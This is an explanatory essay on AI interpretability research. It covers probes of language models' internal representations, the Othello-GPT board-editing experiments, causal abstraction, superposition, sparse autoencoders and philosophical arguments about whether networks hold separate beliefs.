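The spelling of a place's name reveals a surprising amount about its location, because some names include a state, as in "Iowa's Dallas County", and places in the same region often have similar names. The claim about world and US places still holds, since the probes recover between 63 and 77 percent of the headroom. The results don't support the suggestion that larger models may have a map of New York City, because the larger model's score there is within the floor's margin of error, and borough names and street numbers could account for it. The claim about dates holds well for entertainment and less well for headlines, especially in the smaller model.

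The evidence from probes for truth is more complicated. When Garg trained and tested the simple predictor on statements that one number is larger than another, it was right 99 percent of the time, so a probe's success on that set alone shows very little. The impressive results come from transfer between subjects. A probe trained on number comparisons correctly classified about 97 percent of statements about Spanish–English translations, where the wording of its training statements was no help.

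But transfer also failed in cases where a probe that tracked truth should have succeeded. A probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right only 7 percent of the time with the smaller model and 55 percent with the larger. With the smaller model, the probe was nearly always wrong, as it would be if it had learned whether the first number was bigger rather than whether the statement was true. These failures count against the claim that any probe trained on true and false statements will find a direction in the activations that goes with truth across several subjects, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that such a direction exists. They also bear on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of uniformity.

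### The user's age and education

Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. The probes were right between 94 and 98 percent of the time when applied after a prompt asking the model about the user. But Garg's simple predictor, which used only words and strings of letters in the conversation, was right between 92 and 98 percent of the time. For each attribute, the probe's score was within the margin of error of the simple predictor's score.

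The simple predictor scored well because language models had written the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and they made the attribute obvious. When Garg trained the predictor on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, it scored only 76 to 90 percent, so it had partly learned GPT-3.5's style. The published scores therefore don't establish that the model represents its user, but they aren't evidence against it either.

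Removing every clue from the conversations would not settle the question, because the model could then only guess. A better test would use clues that take some knowledge to interpret. For example, a user who mentions watching the first Moon landing at school is probably over sixty, but a predictor based only on word counts from other conversations could not infer this.

### Probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable

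Most of these probes test for facts about particular things. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues asked whether language models represent what kinds of events can happen. Brown University's *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026) illustrates their four categories with ways to cool a drink: using ice is probable, snow improbable, fire impossible and yesterday inconceivable. The sentences came from *Shades of Zero* (2025), which found that people rate impossible and inconceivable events as about equally unlikely, close to zero, yet can tell them apart, so likelihood alone is not enough to sort the sentences as people do.

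Lepori and colleagues used a simpler method than fitting a classifier:

1. Run a model on two sentences that differ only in category, such as the ones about snow and fire.
2. Subtract the activations at the full stop of one sentence from those of the other.
3. Average the differences over many pairs to get a single direction.
4. For a new pair, check which sentence's activations lie further along that direction.

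In models with at least two billion parameters, these directions sorted new pairs at least as well as the probabilities the model gave to the sentences, and sometimes far better. They also outperformed random directions and the directions in which activations vary most. For improbable and impossible events, the hardest pair of categories, Brown University reports an accuracy of about 85 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

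Some of the tests make simple explanations unlikely. Lepori and colleagues found the directions using violations of physics, such as baking a cake inside a freezer, and then tested them on other impossibilities, such as a person being born with wings. One set of test sentences included pairs like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", which contain the same words, so a predictor that only counted words could do no better than chance. A full floor of Garg's kind, including word order, would still be useful.

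The directions also reflected how people disagreed about whether an event was possible. Lepori and colleagues trained a simple model to predict, from a sentence's position along three of the directions, what share of people would call the event possible. It predicted 9 percent for cleaning a cloud and 67 percent for staying awake for five days, while the true figures were 5 and 53 percent. A version that used sentence probability predicted close to 60 percent for both.

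Michael Lepori describes the results as evidence that models have encoded "something like the causal constraints of the real world". The results show that models distinguish events that violate such constraints from merely rare ones, but not that models represent the constraints themselves. A direction might separate snow from fire because the model has learned that fire heats things, or because it has learned more generally which descriptions people treat as absurd. Lepori and colleagues suggest testing many violations of physics to see which ones a model classes as impossible. That would reveal more about any underlying theory, especially if the model made systematic mistakes.

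### Information that is present but unused

A probe can outperform a demanding baseline and still find information that fails Harding's criterion of use. Nanda points out that the probe may detect a by-product of some other computation, or a leftover that no longer has a function. Leftovers are likely in a transformer because each layer adds to the residual stream, so information stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Nanda found that Othello-GPT had computed the board state by layer 4, but a probe trained on layer 6 could still read it.

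Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) report in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* that the board representation affects Othello-GPT's next move only at certain layers, and that the network seems to develop and use it about halfway through. Probes can read the board from a wider range of layers.

Othello-GPT may not need the whole board to predict legal moves late in the game. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg applied the network's final step to each layer's output to find the first layer where its predictions matched the legal moves exactly. From around move 30, that layer often came before the first one where their probes read all 64 squares correctly. They suspect that the network has a simpler method for these positions, in which few squares are empty and most of those are legal, and that it uses this method alongside the board. Even a probe that reads every square correctly in such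 a position doesn't show which method produced the move.

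## Changing internal states and predicting new behaviour

To find out whether Othello-GPT uses the board that probes can read from its activations, researchers change those activations and check whether the predicted moves change to match the altered board. This directly tests the condition that a world model be causal.

### Editing the board

Li and colleagues ran the first such test in 2022. They took a partial game, picked one square, and altered the activations until their nonlinear probe reported a different state for that square. The list of moves stayed the same. If L measures how far the probe's report is from the desired board, each small step of the edit is

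x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x,

where x is the list of activations and α sets the size of the step. Training a probe works in much the same way, except that training changes the probe's weights and leaves the activations alone. One edit was not enough, because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier moves, whose activations nobody had altered. After an edit at one layer, the next layer often put the old colour back. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the edit at five successive layers.

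They scored the result by taking as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, then adding up the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. By this measure, the predictions had 2.68 errors on average without the edit and 0.12 with it. Every illegal move in the list takes the place of a legal one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the predictions were exactly the legal moves on the altered board in at least 94 percent of the 1,000 cases.

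Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce. The average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This result is more impressive because the network can't have learned from its training games which moves are legal on such boards. A network that had only associated lists of moves with legal replies would have had no basis for predicting them.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg got similar results by vector addition. To turn a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added a multiple of the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. This left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left only 0.02. They also edited 1,000 positions from late in the game, where the network often computes the legal moves before its representation of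 the board is complete. Those edits left 0.112 errors on average, so the network still uses the board representation at that stage, even if it also has another method.

Edits can also show which squares matter for a move. Li and colleagues altered the network's representation of one square at a time and recorded how much the probability of its top move changed. The move depended mainly on the discs that made it legal in the network trained on random games, but on many other discs as well in the network trained on championship games. This would be expected if the second network had learned something about good play.

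Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, illustrate how much such experiments establish with the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If a probe can predict refusals from some activations, those activations contain information about refusal. If changing them changes how often the chatbot refuses, they affect refusal under the conditions tested, but other mechanisms may also affect it, and the effect may disappear when users find new ways to trick the chatbot. By the same reasoning, the Othello edits show that certain directions control the predicted moves across the positions tested. They don't show how the network computes the board state or how it uses that state to predict a move.

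### One board for two games

A good way to test the directions further is to use them on a different game. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks of Othello-GPT's size on pairs of games, with 20 million lists of moves from each. They paired ordinary Othello with three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of an enclosed line, and any discs between them keep their colour.
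- In DelFlank, the starting discs are spread out, players may move next to any disc of their own, and enclosed discs disappear from the board.
- Iago is ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled.

They then used a probe trained on ordinary Othello to edit boards in NoMidFlip and DelFlank. It worked nearly as well as probes trained on those games. This is surprising for DelFlank, because the two probes' directions were only moderately similar, with a cosine of about 0.67, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Predictions from a description fitted to one game were correct for another, which is stronger evidence for that description than further success on ordinary Othello would be.

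For Iago, the two sets of directions looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. Rotating one set to fit the other raised this to 0.98, while the same procedure raised it to only 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues also found a single rotation for the activations themselves. When they fed the network an ordinary Othello game and applied this rotation at any layer except the last, the network predicted the right moves under the scrambled names almost perfectly.

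Sharing a board between games creates a difficulty when the same moves are legal in both but lead to different positions, as often happens with Othello and NoMidFlip. Chawla and colleagues traced how the network handles this. A feed-forward block in layer 4 responds to squares on which the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes that signal to the feed-forward block in the same layer. Before any move had settled which game was being played, the network gave Othello's moves 48 percent of the probability it assigned to moves that only one of the games allows. Steering the three components raised this share to 68 percent or lowered it to 1 percent, depending on the direction, while steering the next most important head in layer 5 had no effect.

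So the network has one format for the state of the board and a separate signal for which rules apply. It has one world model if we count state models and two if we count transition models.

DelFlank shows the limits of this sharing. Its games soon diverge from Othello, and out of 20 million random ones, only about 19 would still be legal Othello games at move 10. When a longer sequence of moves is legal in both games, the network treats it as Othello. A layer-5 probe then predicts the Othello board with about 99 percent accuracy, while a probe for the DelFlank board reaches only 67 percent. Steering towards DelFlank works in layers 2 and 3 but not in layer 5, so the network seems to settle on which game it is before layer 5. Chawla and colleagues trained each network only once and always mixed two games equally. A model trained on the whole variety of human text might be organised differently.

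### Many local rules

A person following a game of Othello updates the board after every move, but Othello-GPT can't do this for long. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg point out that it would need one layer per move, and the network has eight layers for games of up to 60 moves.

The network seems to rely on many local rules instead. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that researchers had found in 2024. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a certain early neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a move at A4 tends to enclose the discs next to it. But the move may have been legal only because it enclosed discs on a diagonal, in which case the discs on B4 and C4 haven't changed, and later layers have to correct the record. The neuron's rule covers only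 this part of the board and does not apply to the same arrangement one row over.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for such neurons. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board whose answers predict how active the neuron is. In layer 5, trees with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70 percent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced rule-like neurons with the outputs of their trees, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed those neurons altogether.

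They also tested individual rules. Suppose H3 is legal because of a certain diagonal. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose trees respond to that diagonal, both in such positions and in positions where H3 is legal because of another line. With squares near the centre excluded, the move lost more than nine tenths of its probability in 34 percent of the first group and 8 percent of the second. The rules are therefore real and fairly specific. But in about two thirds of the first group the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so the trees miss much of what the network does. Singh and colleagues note that the trees leave out "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and don't take the form of such rules.

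These findings don't refute the world model, although people sometimes present them that way. The network can contain both a board and a bag of heuristics, and each description depends on the other, because the early rules produce the record of the board and the later ones take it as their input. Even writing down the decision trees requires mentioning the states of squares.

The local rules are, however, an alternative to a single general rule for legal moves. That rule comes to 960 patterns for the 60 squares on which players can move, if it is written out separately for each direction and length of enclosed line. A network that stored all 960 would predict the same moves as one that applied the general rule, but damage would affect it differently. Singh and colleagues could weaken one pattern while largely sparing others for the same square, as we would expect if the patterns were separate.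 The evidence for a state model in Othello-GPT is therefore much better than the evidence for a compact transition model or a compact rule of legality. However, a transformer of this kind may be unable to apply one rule to every square without keeping a copy for each.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The theory of causal abstraction states in general terms what the Othello edits test. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares neural networks to the weather or an economy, where many small variables interact and people look for a description with fewer, larger ones. For a network, this description is a high-level algorithm, and it is acceptable if changing one of its variables has the same result as making the matching change in the network.

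Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both don't. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

1. Let B₁ be whether the first pair matches.
2. Let B₂ be whether the second pair matches.
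3. Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

In a small network built by hand, two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where the numbers x₁ and x₂ stand for the first pair of objects. Both units are zero exactly when x₁ = x₂, so together they correspond to B₁.

To test the match, we run the network on an input whose first pair matches and whose second pair doesn't, and it answers no. Next we run it on an input whose first pair doesn't match, copy the values of those two units, and paste them into the first run. With B₁ changed to reflect this, the algorithm has two mismatched pairs and answers yes, so the network should too. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree.

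Training rarely produces such a simple correspondence. In an earlier study, researchers found no set of neurons that corresponded to B₁ in a network that had learned this task from examples, but after rotating the space of activations, they found directions that did. Geiger, Harding and Icard require more generally that a system carries out a computation only if some translation of its states matches the computation under intervention. Their principle doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be.

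### When any algorithm fits

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if any invertible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps, and the set of possible inputs must be countable, as the set of all texts is. The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that at every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it.

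The first means that the activations at any layer still contain the whole input, so a complicated enough translation can calculate any intermediate step of any algorithm from them. The second means that the translation can then choose activations that lead to whatever answer the algorithm requires. The translation does the computing and the network merely stores the input, which is the same concern that was raised earlier about powerful probes.

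The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They compared the models with an algorithm that checks whether the second half of the sentence repeats or reverses the order of the names, and picks a name accordingly. With a flexible translation, the match was perfect even for models with random weights, which can't do the task. When the translation was limited to rotations, the match was nearly perfect only in a fully trained model.

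This contrast is reassuring for the Othello-GPT result, since Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg edited the model's board by adding fixed directions. But allowing only linear translations assumes that networks store information linearly. If a network stores something in another way, a linear method will miss it, and a more flexible method may find things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade the complexity of a translation against its accuracy. Description length gives at least a partial answer. The translation is part of our description of the network, so we should include its length, and a translation that does the whole computation itself doesn't make the description shorter. This rules out the extreme cases but doesn't set an exact limit on complexity.

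Geiger, Harding and Icard connect the theorem to earlier arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough account of computation, ordinary physical systems carry out almost any computation. They accept the theorem but find it less damaging than it looks. Even a strange translation identifies changes to the network that change B₁, which is a real form of control. They doubt that we can ask for more if we only want to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs.

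They acknowledge that many people will feel otherwise, and give an example that shows why. In it, a circuit computes B₁ and the final answer but never compares the second pair by itself. Since B₂ follows from B₁ and the final answer, the circuit runs the three-step algorithm under some translation. However, an experimenter has to rewire part of the circuit to change B₁ while keeping B₂ fixed.

According to Geiger and colleagues, a contrived translation is of no use for new inputs. Suppose a child succeeds at the task with shapes and faces. If we explain this by the three-step algorithm, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too. A translation tailored to shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this unless it reflects how the child deals with new objects. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and colleagues in which variables found by linear methods helped to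 predict how language models would handle altered versions of a task, such as one with prices in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

The reply changes the standard from fit to prediction, as Dennett would recommend, but the new inputs have to differ enough from those used to fit the translation. Sutter and colleagues measured their perfect matches on sentences that were new but of the same kind, and random networks still passed.

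### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the translation doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR in several ways, for example by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

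Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. First they searched for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, and found many that did so perfectly. Each circuit also allowed several consistent interpretations of what its neurons compute. Then they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps under intervention. Both algorithms matched perfectly, each in more than one part of the network.

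A network with two binary inputs is an extreme case, because it has only four possible inputs and so leaves little room for rival explanations to differ. Othello's boards and moves constrain an explanation far more. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify a network's one true algorithm by examining its parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring a unique explanation and judge explanations by whether they support prediction and control. On that view, two explanations can both be acceptable as long as they make the same predictions about new inputs and interventions.

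An intervention can also succeed for the wrong reason. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described such an "interpretability illusion" for edits to a subspace, meaning one or a few directions in activation space. A small invented example shows how it works. Suppose a layer contains two numbers, u and v. The first is 1 when a sentence is singular and −1 when it is plural, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for every real sentence, though changing it would affect them. The network gets its answer from a third number, w, which is stored elsewhere and is also 1 for singular and −1 for plural. Its output is w + 3v, and a positive output means "singular".

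A researcher now edits the diagonal direction, which combines u and v equally. For a plural sentence, (u, v) is (−1, 0). Replacing its component along the diagonal with that of a singular sentence, (1, 0), gives (0, 1). The output changes from −1 to −1 + 3 = 2, and the answer becomes "singular". The edit changes the answer through a route that the network doesn't normally use, because u has no effect on the output and v never varies without the edit. The result therefore doesn't show that the researcher has found where the network stores number.

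Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing activations that no real input produces. The example shows a danger in this, since (0, 1) never occurs naturally. One precaution is to edit u and v separately, which here would reveal that u does nothing. Sutter and colleagues note that other researchers have disputed some of these criticisms of intervention methods. A dormant route seems an unlikely explanation of the Othello-GPT results, because it would have to respond correctly for all the squares tested, including on impossible boards, and nothing in training would have favoured its development.

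### Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

If prediction is what earns an attribution, the most direct test is to look inside a network while it handles familiar inputs and predict what it will do with unfamiliar ones. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried this on 270 small transformers that classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data equally well:

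- The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing parentheses as opening ones.
- The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones.

Every training string satisfied both the counting rule and the nesting rule, or neither. The string "())(()" separates them, because it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but its third symbol has no opening parenthesis to match. The transformers differed in depth, other training settings and random starting weights. All of them classified at least 99 percent of ordinary strings correctly, but on 1,000 strings like this one, some followed the counting rule, some nearly followed the nesting rule, and a few used only the first symbol.

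The researchers used only ordinary strings to look for attention heads that pick out the positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. They expected transformers with such a head to follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 transformers with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with such a head followed the rule on most of the unfamiliar strings. Of all the transformers that did so, 68 percent had such a head.

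Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compared predictions based on attention heads with predictions based on training settings alone. They measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen nesting transformer above a randomly chosen transformer of another kind, where guessing gives 0.5. The heads scored 0.85 and the settings 0.95. Inspecting the heads gave better predictions only for combinations of settings that were new to the predictors, where the heads scored 0.73 and the settings 0.54.

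A second experiment used 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. Given "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", a model that has learned the structure of the sentence begins with "Does", while one that just moves the first auxiliary verb begins with "Doesn't". Of the models with an attention head that picks out the main verb's auxiliary, 76 percent mostly used the structural rule. But knowing whether a model has such a head improves predictions only slightly. The published figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly used the structural rule, so always guessing that rule would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for guesses based on the heads.

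The researchers intervened on the parentheses transformers by making every head attend equally to all earlier symbols, which removes whatever pattern it had. Some transformers then followed the nesting rule less well, as expected if the heads helped to apply it. Others, whose heads had switched between two patterns depending on the end of the string, followed it better. The heads in this second group were a reliable sign of the nesting rule but interfered with it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues compare such findings to the link between red hair and people's tolerance of painkillers, which is useful for prediction although nobody thinks hair colour causes the tolerance.

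The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effect on these strings was only weakly correlated with its effect on unfamiliar ones. Part of a network may matter for unfamiliar inputs even if removing it makes no difference to familiar ones.

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues describe their aim as instrumentalist: they want to know which rule a transformer will follow, whether or not the pattern they observe is part of the mechanism. The experiment supports attributing the nesting rule to a whole transformer, since that attribution correctly predicted its behaviour on a new kind of input, but not the claim that the head represents nesting, because in many cases the head fails Harding's criterion of use. The experiment lacks the kind of evidence that the Othello edits provide, and correlations across many networks can't replace it.

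The method also requires many similar networks whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is already known. A company that trains a large language model has only a few versions of it to compare, and no short list of rules the model might be following. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues add that a single attention head tends to matter less in a larger model, which makes it harder to find a pattern that predicts the model's behaviour.

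## When a network's parts cannot be cleanly separated

The experiments so far all pick something out of a network, such as a direction, an attention head or a group of neurons. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that some networks contain nothing that can be picked out as an individual belief, and that if human minds work like those networks, nobody has any beliefs. They took no position on whether human minds do work that way.

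The argument starts from propositional modularity, an assumption behind everyday talk about belief. We treat beliefs as separate states, each with its own content, that individually cause actions and other beliefs. For example, Henry can forget during a nap that the car keys are in the refrigerator and forget nothing else. Inspector Clouseau believes that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train is out of service. When the butler claims to have stayed at the hotel and come back on the train, either belief would be enough for Clouseau to infer that the butler is lying. We assume there is a fact about which belief he used.

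### Sixteen sentences in one network

To show how a network could lack such states, Ramsey and colleagues trained one, Network A, to judge whether 16 sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). It had 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output. By the end of training, the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. Network A also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which it had not been trained on.

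If every input connects to every hidden unit, Network A has 73 adjustable numbers. "Dogs have fur" switches on eight inputs, so 41 of the numbers contribute to the answer, and each of those also contributes to the answers for other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that no part of the network represents the proposition that dogs have fur. They therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether that proposition played a role in a particular answer.

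They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs", and found differences from Network A throughout the weights. Countless other networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that these have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Psychologists, by contrast, treat people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group.

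The comparison doesn't show that adding a sentence has to change the whole network. In Ramsey and colleagues' coding, two of the inputs are on only when the sentence is about having eggs. Someone could add "Fish have eggs" to Network A by changing only the eight weights that lead from those two inputs, so that the hidden units respond as they do to "Fish have fins". The network's answers to the original sixteen sentences would not change. Training another network on seventeen sentences was unlikely to reveal this.

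If the argument is right about the networks, one might conclude either that beliefs don't exist or only that people have been wrong about what they are like. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy about the planets without showing that Ptolemy's planets didn't exist, whereas chemists who explained burning by oxygen concluded that phlogiston didn't exist. Ramsey and colleagues think beliefs would be rejected as phlogiston was, because nothing in Network A resembles them closely enough, though they admit that such decisions are judgment calls.

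### Replies to the 1990 argument

Ramsey and colleagues considered whether their networks might store propositions separately in a way that is hard to notice. A word processor may scatter a sentence across a computer's memory, but someone who knows the system can still delete that sentence alone. They could not rule out a similar encoding in their networks, and conceded that discovering one would seriously undermine their argument.

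Researchers have since found something like separate storage in Othello-GPT. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the model's record of a single square by adding one direction to its activations, though nobody could find the colour of the disc on D5 by looking at the weights. This result covers only temporary records. Ramsey and colleagues deny that an activation pattern could be a belief, because someone can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. A language model's lasting knowledge is in its weights, where the evidence for separate storage is weaker.

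Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that networks like A have no separate part for each proposition, but argues that the propositions can still be causes, because a state that involves many units can have effects. Egan compares this to genetics, where a gene can have a distinct role in causing a disease even if the chemical structures that make it up form no natural unit in biochemistry. Egan's example, sickle-cell anaemia, is awkward because biochemists had traced the disease to a single changed amino acid in the 1950s, but the general point doesn't depend on it. Egan also cites a simple network, built by Forster and Saidel, in which one can add or delete a single representation even though it involves many units.

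In "Real Patterns", Dennett describes statements about belief as indirect measurements of dispositions that run through the whole brain and body. He thinks beliefs were never supposed to be separate items in the head, and that they seem sharply distinct because we state them in words, which are distinct. On this view beliefs still have causal powers, because finding a pattern that predicts what will happen when we vary something is the same as finding a causal power. For example, a "Free Lunch" sign at a restaurant draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd much better than its typeface does.

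Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, replies to Ramsey and colleagues that everyday psychology is more a craft than a theory. People can be very good at predicting each other while having false ideas about why their predictions work. *Dennett's Response to Eliminativism*, a set of University of Hong Kong course notes, compares them to a pilot who flies well with a mistaken theory of flight. On this view, the 1990 argument would refute people's theory of why their predictions work, but would not undermine their skill at predicting.

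This reply protects most attributions of belief, but not the assumption that Clouseau used one particular belief and not the other. If either belief would have led him to accuse the butler, we would predict the same accusation whichever he used. To find out which he used, we would have to remove one belief and see whether he still accused the butler. Researchers can try this with a network, but it will fail if every way of removing the information about the hotel also disturbs the information about the train.

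### Superposition

Two pieces of information can interfere with each other because their directions in activation space overlap. Suppose a layer has only two dimensions but has to store three features, A, B and C. It can give each feature a direction of length 1, at 120 degrees to the other two. To read a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that feature's direction and adds up the results. If only A is present, with strength 1, reading A gives 1, but reading B or C gives cos 120° = −0.5 instead of 0.

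| Active features | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When A and B are both active, the readout for each is half its correct value. When all three are active, their directions cancel out, and no readout of any kind can distinguish this from none being active.

The three readings always add up to zero, so no edit can change one of them without changing at least one of the others. If only B is active and a researcher adds A's direction, B's reading falls from 1 to 0.5 and C's falls from −0.5 to −1. A later layer can still recover which features are active as long as few are active at once. A threshold that counts a feature as active when its reading is above 0.25 gives the correct result unless all three are active.

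Overlap distorts readings less in layers with more dimensions. The dot product of two random directions in a space of d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.04 for Othello-GPT's 512 dimensions. If 20 other features are active, together they typically shift a reading by about 0.2. A network can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, provided that most are inactive most of the time. Interpretability researchers call this superposition.

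Othello-GPT can store a board without superposition. Two numbers are enough to distinguish whether a square is mine, theirs or empty, so the 64 squares take 128 numbers, and a layer holds 512. The clean edits of single squares are therefore weak evidence that editing will work as well in a model that stores far more features than it has dimensions.

Overlap also differs from the distributed storage that *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia* (Dennett, 1989) describes. Finding a hidden unit that is on whenever the subject is dogs doesn't establish that the unit is the symbol for "dog", or that the network keeps its information about dogs there. In some networks, disabling such a unit leaves the network recognising dogs almost as well as before. But the network stops working if someone disables the units that look like noise and keeps the ones with clear meanings.

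### Is there one true list of features?

A researcher who hopes to split a network into its features has to assume more than superposition. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes the weak hypothesis that networks represent many features as directions from the strong hypothesis that they represent all or nearly all features this way. The post treats the weak hypothesis as well supported and the strong one as speculative.

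Much of the research on features also assumes that a person can understand each direction on its own. The post's counterexample is a variable that a program uses to count how many times it has repeated a step. If a network had such a counter, looking at the texts that activate it most would be unlikely to reveal its purpose, because it makes sense only as part of the procedure that uses it.

Some knowledge may not correspond to any direction in a network's activations. A chess player might keep a mental picture of the board, but if every use of the picture required a stored rule, applying that rule would require another, and so on forever. At some point the player must respond correctly without consulting a rule. The post follows Dennett in calling such knowledge tacit. Othello-GPT seems to have both explicit and tacit knowledge. It has directions for the squares, but its knowledge of how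 discs flip seems to lie in many local rules and circuits. Someone who accepts only explicit representations would therefore say it has a state model but no transition model.

There may be more than one way to list even a network's explicit features. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes using three directions for red, blue and green and three for circle, triangle and square, all at right angles. A sparse autoencoder could learn those six directions. With more units, it could instead learn nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. If each direction has length 1, describing a red triangle takes two of the six units at strength 1, or one of the nine at strength √2, about 1.4. Training favours the nine because it penalises an autoencoder for using many units at once, or for high total strength. A researcher would then find a unit for red triangles, although the network had stored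 colour and shape separately.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and Al Moubayed (2025) found evidence of such problems in autoencoders trained on language models. They inserted units from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some replaced similar units, but others improved the smaller autoencoder's performance, so its list of features had been incomplete. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions the first had learned. Many of those directions were combinations of directions from a smaller autoencoder, much as "red triangle" combines "red" and "triangle".

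Making an autoencoder larger therefore adds missing features but also splits or combines existing ones, and neither the smaller nor the larger one gives a complete list of indivisible units. Leask and Al Moubayed suggest either using other methods to find such units or choosing the size that suits the task. Williams and colleagues would accept the second option. Biologists explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of ion channels, but treat firing as a single event when they study a circuit, without asking which level is real.

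### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network has a fractured representation when separate mechanisms do what one could do. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks with the same behaviour, one of which seems to have a fractured representation. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, and running either network on every pixel draws the same slightly lopsided skull.

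Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred the first network. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them to produce the next generation. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the resulting network in ordinary layers. They gave a second network the same architecture but random weights, and used gradient descent, the standard method, to train it to reproduce the picture. The two networks produce pictures that look identical.

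Since the only input is a position in the picture, each neuron's responses can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in an early layer, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, nothing is symmetric until the output. Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. One weight in the bred network changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

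A simplified example shows why networks with the same output can respond differently when a parameter changes. Let g be a function that draws an eye around zero, and let x be the horizontal distance from the middle of the face. One network computes g(|x| − c), while another computes g(x − c₁) + g(x + c₂). If c, c₁ and c₂ are all 3, both networks draw eyes at 3 and −3. Changing c to 4 moves both eyes outwards, but changing c₁ to 4 moves only one. The second network's representation is fractured, although we can still accurately describe the network as storing two eye positions. If changing c₁ also bent the jaw, the representation would be entangled as well, and that description would no longer be accurate.

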